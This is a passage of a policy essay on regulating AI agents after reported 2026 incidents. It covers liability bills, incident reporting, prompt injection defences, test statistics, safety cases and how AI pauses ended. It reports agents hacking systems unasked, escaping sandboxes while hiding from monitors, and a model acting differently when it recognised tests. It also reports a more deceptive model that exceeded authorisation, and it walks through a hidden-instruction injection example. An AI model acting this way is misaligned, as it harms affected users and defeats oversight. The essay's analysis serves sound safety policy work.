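Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. It is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, described it as only a start. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, an internal safety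 team does little good unless someone outside the company also hears its warnings.

Some measures short of a recall or pause are stronger. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which at Anthropic means desks, badges and company laptops, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports.

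Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, under which the National Security Agency would normally have 30 days to examine a powerful model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would look for abilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency could find that a model can hack but miss that it hacks unasked when it gets stuck. Anthropic missed the extent of that problem in its own testing before release, and auditors could miss it too.

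### Reporting incidents

An incident report might help prevent the next incident, though not the one it describes. If OpenAI's agents did attack RubyGems, a prompt investigation in May could have exposed the problem two months before the agents reached Hugging Face. Reports would also give a regulator the failure rate it needs.

Disclosure has been poor in practice, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants companies to be legally required to tell the victims when rogue agents breach their systems. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that in October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, warned developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents" and repair the harm, but did not specify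 the consequences of disobeying. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary system modelled on aviation's.

Any reporting duty has the same limit, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took months to find its January breach.

### Liability

If companies have to pay for the harm their agents cause, they can choose the cheapest way to avoid it. A developer might add filters to one product and withdraw another, without an official having to decide what to do about each.

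The main obstacle today is intent, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a company can truthfully say it didn't know what its agent was doing. Two lawsuits are testing other legal approaches. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and wants a temporary injunction that would, among other things, pause the company's development of new models without guardrails approved by a third party.

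Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close the gap. Someone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would be liable. A developer would also be liable, under both civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. After the disclosures of 2026, no large developer could plausibly deny knowing that its agents could hack, so the argument in court would be about what counts as "reasonable safeguards". The tools that stopped the replayed attacks would be an obvious benchmark. The bill covers only hacking, so it would do nothing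 about deleted files or a false tip to the police.

An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and so open their makers to more kinds of legal claims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI. This objection is much weaker than the one against a recall, since a careful company could keep selling its systems.

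Liability has two weaknesses that matter more. First, developers can use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright notes that one of the largest developers now tells business customers in its terms that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, although those customers can't retrain the model. Second, a company can pay only what it has. Florida governor Ron DeSantis pointed out that if rogue agents emptied millions of accounts, the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would not get their money back. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes an October panel in Washington that discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Insurers would have trouble setting a price because they don't know the failure rate either.

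### Which measure fits which incident

| Kind of incident | Would plausibly have prevented it | Would mainly expose or limit it | Little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test agents use a connection left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's four breaches | Cutting the connection; blocking filters | Audit of the test; incident reporting | Agent identities |
| Test agents escape isolation, as at Hugging Face | Monitoring, if staff act on the alarm | Audit, reporting, liability | Narrow permissions; approval of each action |
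| A customer's agent hacks a site to finish a task, as with the gym class | Blocking filters; approval, if the request shows the method | Identities, reporting, liability | Narrow permissions on the user's own accounts |
| An agent damages what its user let it touch, as with the deleted files | Approval; narrow permissions | Liability | No internet access; identities |
| An agent submits a real form or a false tip | Approval; a list of permitted sites; Anthropic's newer blocking tools | Identities, reporting | Liability for hacking |
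| Planted text makes an agent pay or reveal something | Narrow permissions; approval | Monitoring, liability | Identities |
| An open-weight agent misbehaves after its owner has removed the protections | None | Refusal by sites that recognise it; liability of the owner | Every measure that depends on a developer |

No measure prevents every kind of incident, but at least one would plausibly have stopped each kind except the last. A general recall wouldn't prevent that kind either, or the two in laboratories. This counts heavily against recalling every general-purpose agent at the necessity step, because approval, permissions and filters together would prevent most of the harm that a recall could, while keeping most of the benefit.

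### Relying on companies whose controls failed

Supporters of a recall can reply that this comparison assumes the milder measures will work, although most of those measures depend on companies whose controls have already failed. Those companies also supplied the evidence for filters, so a regulator who accepts filters instead of a recall is, for now, trusting the companies' own claims that filters work.

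This is a strong reply to the White House accord and to any other measure that a company can abandon when it becomes inconvenient, but it is less persuasive against binding rules. Congress would have to pass a law either to compel most of these measures or to allow a recall of all agents, so the fair comparison is between those two laws. In Europe, the Commission can already ask a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and the fines for failing to comply are the same in both cases.

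Some of the measures can be carried out without the developer. JPMorgan decides what gets into its accounts, and under Warner's bill the FTC would decide which agents large platforms must admit. A recall depends on the developer to switch off its agents, and the developer is also best placed to know whether it missed any.

A recall puts more pressure on a developer than an order to improve its filters, because a developer under such an order can keep selling its agents while it argues about the details. A regulator could create much of the same pressure by setting a deadline for independent tests of the filters and withdrawing the agents of any company that missed it.

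### A narrower recall

An authority could narrow Marcus's October proposal further and recall only agents that take consequential actions on the open internet without a person's approval. Chatbots, coding agents on closed networks, and agents restricted to a list of sites would stay on sale.

The case that this version is necessary is much stronger. The milder alternative would be to leave such agents unsupervised and rely on the filters. But Claude Code's filters missed one breach even in Anthropic's own replays, and no outsider has published a comparable test. An authority could reasonably conclude that filters alone are not yet an equally effective substitute. Under the precautionary principle, it could reach that conclusion provisionally while demanding the customer records needed to settle the question.

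Lesser measures would also burden users less than a recall or pause. Programmers would keep most of their measured gains, which came from tools that work alongside a developer. Always-on assistants such as Dots would lose the most. The woman with the ill-fitting kettle lid could keep her agent, but she would have to look at the return form before the agent sent it.

So the narrow recall could pass the test that the general one fails, at least as a temporary measure. It is hardly a recall in Marcus's sense, though, because developers could comply within days by adding an approval step, without taking their products off the market. It would be more like the Autopilot recall, and could fail the same way if users could undo the fix. The order would have to specify which actions need approval and prevent users from turning the check off, and even then it would not stop users from approving everything.

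## When would agents count as fixed?

A developer could end the narrow recall by adding an approval step. Ending a recall of every general-purpose agent would be harder, because someone would have to decide that the agents are fixed. The decision could rest on any of three exit conditions:

- The developer repairs a named fault, as Boeing did before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again.
- Tests show that failures are rarer than an agreed limit.
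- A regulator accepts a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Prompt injection has no known repair

The breaches of summer 2026 didn't depend on prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that a stranger has planted in text it reads. A developer could therefore eliminate the tendency behind those breaches and still sell agents that strangers can hijack.

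Suppose the woman's agent opens the retailer's returns page to send back her kettle, and someone has hidden an instruction there for agents to forward the customer's latest bank statement to a certain address. The scaffold adds the page's text to the model's next input, after the developer's standing instructions and the woman's request. The model receives all of this, including the hidden instruction, as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. If it predicts a command to send the statement, the scaffold runs that command with her credentials.

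David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed. His December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published without his surname, explains why the defence against SQL injection doesn't work for language models. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as code. A language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so the two can't be separated in this way. Developers can still make attacks harder by labelling outside text as data or training a model to give it less weight.

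OpenAI said much the same that month. It compared prompt injection to online scams and thought anyone was unlikely to ever fully solve the problem.

Test results from late 2025 support the same conclusion. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Models themselves have improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it reported that a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time in an outside company's test, well below the rate for rival models. But an attacker succeeded about a third of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100. Newer models may well do better, but planting text on web pages costs almost nothing, so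 an attacker can make many attempts.

A more reliable defence is to limit what the agent can do after it reads a stranger's text. One proposal that David C describes would reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text. The retailer has no right to see the woman's bank statements, so an agent that had read the retailer's page couldn't fetch one. But it also couldn't search her inbox for the order number. The proposal's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

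David C also points to a less drastic design from researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. One model plans the job from the user's request alone, and another reads the outside text but can't use tools. In their tests, the design completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is small, but the design suits jobs that the model can plan in advance. People buy general-purpose agents partly to deal with surprises, and an agent can't respond to one unless what it reads can change what it does.

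A recall that lasted until somebody solved prompt injection would therefore probably be permanent. David C's advice suggests a condition that developers could meet. They would assume that an attack will succeed and limit what the attacker would gain. If the agent can only fill in return forms, the worst outcome is an unwanted return. He writes that if the remaining risk is still intolerable, the system may not be a good use for a language model. An inspector can check an agent's permissions much more easily than a model's tendencies.

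### How many clean tests would be enough

With a limit on the failure rate, nobody needs to know the cause of the failures, but testers do need a lot of trials. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

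(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. Even if all 141,006 evaluation runs in Anthropic's July review had been free of failures, they would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 47,000.

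A large developer could afford three million automated trials, but a failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. At that rate, a service that handled ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure meant a misfiled photograph, but not if it meant a break-in to a computer system.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. Running the same 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each produces three million results but covers only 1,000 situations. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the observed rate was 63%. Attacks must have nearly always failed in some situations and succeeded much more often in others. Attackers will look for the situations where they are more likely to succeed,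 and an average rate doesn't show how vulnerable those are.

Testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, they need twice as many clean trials to support the same claim. They arguably also have to restart the count whenever the developer changes the model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. At that pace, evidence about one version may be out of date before testers finish collecting it.

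### Agents that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. An AI model can also behave differently when it picks up on signs of a test, such as an implausible company name, even if nobody programmed it to.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train away this kind of behaviour. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding or misreporting information, fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

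This makes a clean record much weaker evidence of safety. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it mistakes a share *u* of the tests for real work, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(*u* × *n*). When *u* is 10%, three million clean trials show only that the rate is below one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials are no evidence of how it behaves with customers.

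Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The newer Claude models that attacked in Anthropic's simulation had recognised that it was a simulation, and might have stopped if they had thought it was real. A test score can therefore be wrong in either direction, and testers can't correct it without knowing what the model would have done outside the test.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which such recognition would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would help as long as models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model that recognises one without writing this down would be harder to catch.

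### What a safety case would have to show

A regulator could combine evidence of repairs and test results in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", and traces them to safety-critical industries. In Britain, for example, an offshore oil platform cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

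A safety case for the woman's shopping agent might include the claim that it will never pay anyone she hasn't chosen. The argument could be that every payment goes through the scaffold, which shows her the recipient and the amount and waits for her approval. The scaffold would have to take those details from the payment order, so that a hijacked model couldn't disguise them. The evidence would be the scaffold's code and its test results. An inspector could check all of this without deciding whether the model is trustworthy, because the argument holds even if the model misbehaves, as long as she reads what she approves.

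A safety case is much harder to write for an agent that does whatever its customer wants, because the agent has no single context. A regulator could accept a safety case for shopping with approved payments and reject one for unsupervised work on the open internet. Agents would then return one use at a time, which is more realistic than a regulator declaring them all fixed at once.

OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star", The Indian Express reports. The company says it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model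 moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group and a board committee may examine the decisions, but they don't need a regulator's approval.

A safety case can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a long record must be safe. A developer preparing a safety case for a popular agent could easily make the same assumption.

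### How the companies ended their pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much evidence it required. It restarted that run on 28 August. Work on customer-facing products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

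Under the new monitoring rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In the 20 September incident, the alarm worked but the kill switch failed, so OpenAI had lifted its August pause before it could reliably follow its own rule.

The pause that followed has also ended, after 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI then repaired these weaknesses, tightened its network and improved its shutdown system. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training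 after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than having found no route at all.

OpenAI tested its defences seriously by attacking them, and it published unflattering results. But these repairs make it harder for agents to escape and easier to stop them, which is different from making them less inclined to try. Outsiders also hadn't checked all the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

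OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had improved in being less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from acting without authorisation.

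This is the best evidence so far that a developer will keep a product off the market because of test results. OpenAI still listed the model as held back in mid-November. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and release later versions, so the model may never return in its original form. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, and its predecessor stayed on sale.

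Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks during the summer. On 30 November it announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei describes such voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

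None of these decisions took an agent away from a customer, so the companies gave up some time and future sales but kept the income from products already in use.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Its members worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. They asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the new organisms from spreading, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

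About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that most could resume under precautions that increased with the suspected risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in the following years as researchers gained experience.

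This pause ended after seven months without proof of safety, because the scientists had a meeting at which to decide and accepted containment as a substitute. But they also wanted to get back to work. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was worried enough to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It let them resume in 1977, after a panel of residents had heard the evidence and recommended additional safeguards.

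The second pause lasted much longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. It was to end once the government had a new policy for deciding which studies to fund.

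A federal advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, but the pause continued for another 19 months while officials turned them into a review procedure. When the pause ended in December 2017, nobody had shown that the research was safe, but experts would now review risky projects before the government funded them. Officials approved two influenza projects under the new rules without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from a journalist in 2019. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind again, pending a stricter policy.

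| Pause | What stopped | Condition for ending it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments worldwide | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists agreed on containment rules after seven months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New US funding | A policy for reviewing projects | The government adopted one after 38 months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI resumed after two weeks |
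| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI resumed after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned release | OpenAI's standards for honesty and staying within scope | Still held back in mid-November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of training its next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety | Due to end in January at the earliest |

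### Ending too late or too early

OpenAI's training pauses ended within weeks, whereas the gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months and the 737 MAX grounding lasted 20. The length of a pause may depend as much on who can end it as on the fault. However, these are only a few cases, and some of OpenAI's faults were much easier to repair than a plane. The government's June restrictions on Anthropic ended in 18 days, when both sides wanted a settlement.

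Officials have reasons to prolong a pause. If they approve an agent and it breaks into a hospital's computers, people will know who approved it. If they wait another year, the delay hurts customers, most of whom won't blame anyone in particular. As long as agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection, a cautious official could also truthfully cite that as a reason to refuse approval.

Companies have the opposite incentive. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A recall would increase the pressure, since the developer would lose subscription income every day. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its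 delay, so investors don't always punish caution. But that was one day's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, and Anthropic was still selling all its products.

The greater danger is that a recall ends too early if the developer decides when to end it, and that it never ends if officials decide without a deadline. OpenAI's failed kill switch shows how a recall can end too early. A developer can correct that mistake by switching a hosted agent off again within minutes, although this won't bring back stolen data. After a long recall, customers who have rebuilt their work around another product may not return. This favours letting agents back early for uses in which a failure can't do much damage, and late for the rest.

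### Expiry dates, staged return and independent sign-off

An expiry date, like the FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders, means officials must justify continuing an order. Under a similar rule, officials would have had to justify continuing the gain-of-function pause for 19 months after the advisory board reported. But a developer could withhold its records and wait for the order to expire. A recall order could deal with this by suspending the time limit until the developer handed over what the regulator needed.

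Returning an agent to use in stages can supply evidence that laboratory tests can't. If a developer first restored an agent to 10,000 customers who each gave it ten tasks a day, it would handle three million tasks in 30 days, all of them real work rather than artificial tests that the model might detect. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the developer could expect about one failure a day and could pause the agent again almost at once, provided that its monitors caught the failure. But some failures would affect people who never agreed to take part. The early stages should therefore include only agents that can't reach outside systems or that need approval to act on them, and agents with open internet access should return last.

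Someone other than the developer should decide when to move to the next stage. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African research firm World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that AI companies policing themselves are "the proverbial wolf guarding the henhouse". Developers have partly accepted the point. Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. According to Mathur, Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block a release. Diario TI reports that Amodei suggests no specific thresholds.

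On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. For the first level, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would be of little use for deciding when to end a recall, because a model can be poor at predicting text and still break into a booking system.

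Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. It could write the tests an agent must pass to return, but then the companies that want their agents back would have founded the body that sets the conditions. A regulator could use its standards but leave the decision to evaluators whom the developers neither choose nor pay. Those evaluators would also need the power to block an agent's return. METR and Redwood Research reported that they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs, but training had already resumed three weeks earlier.
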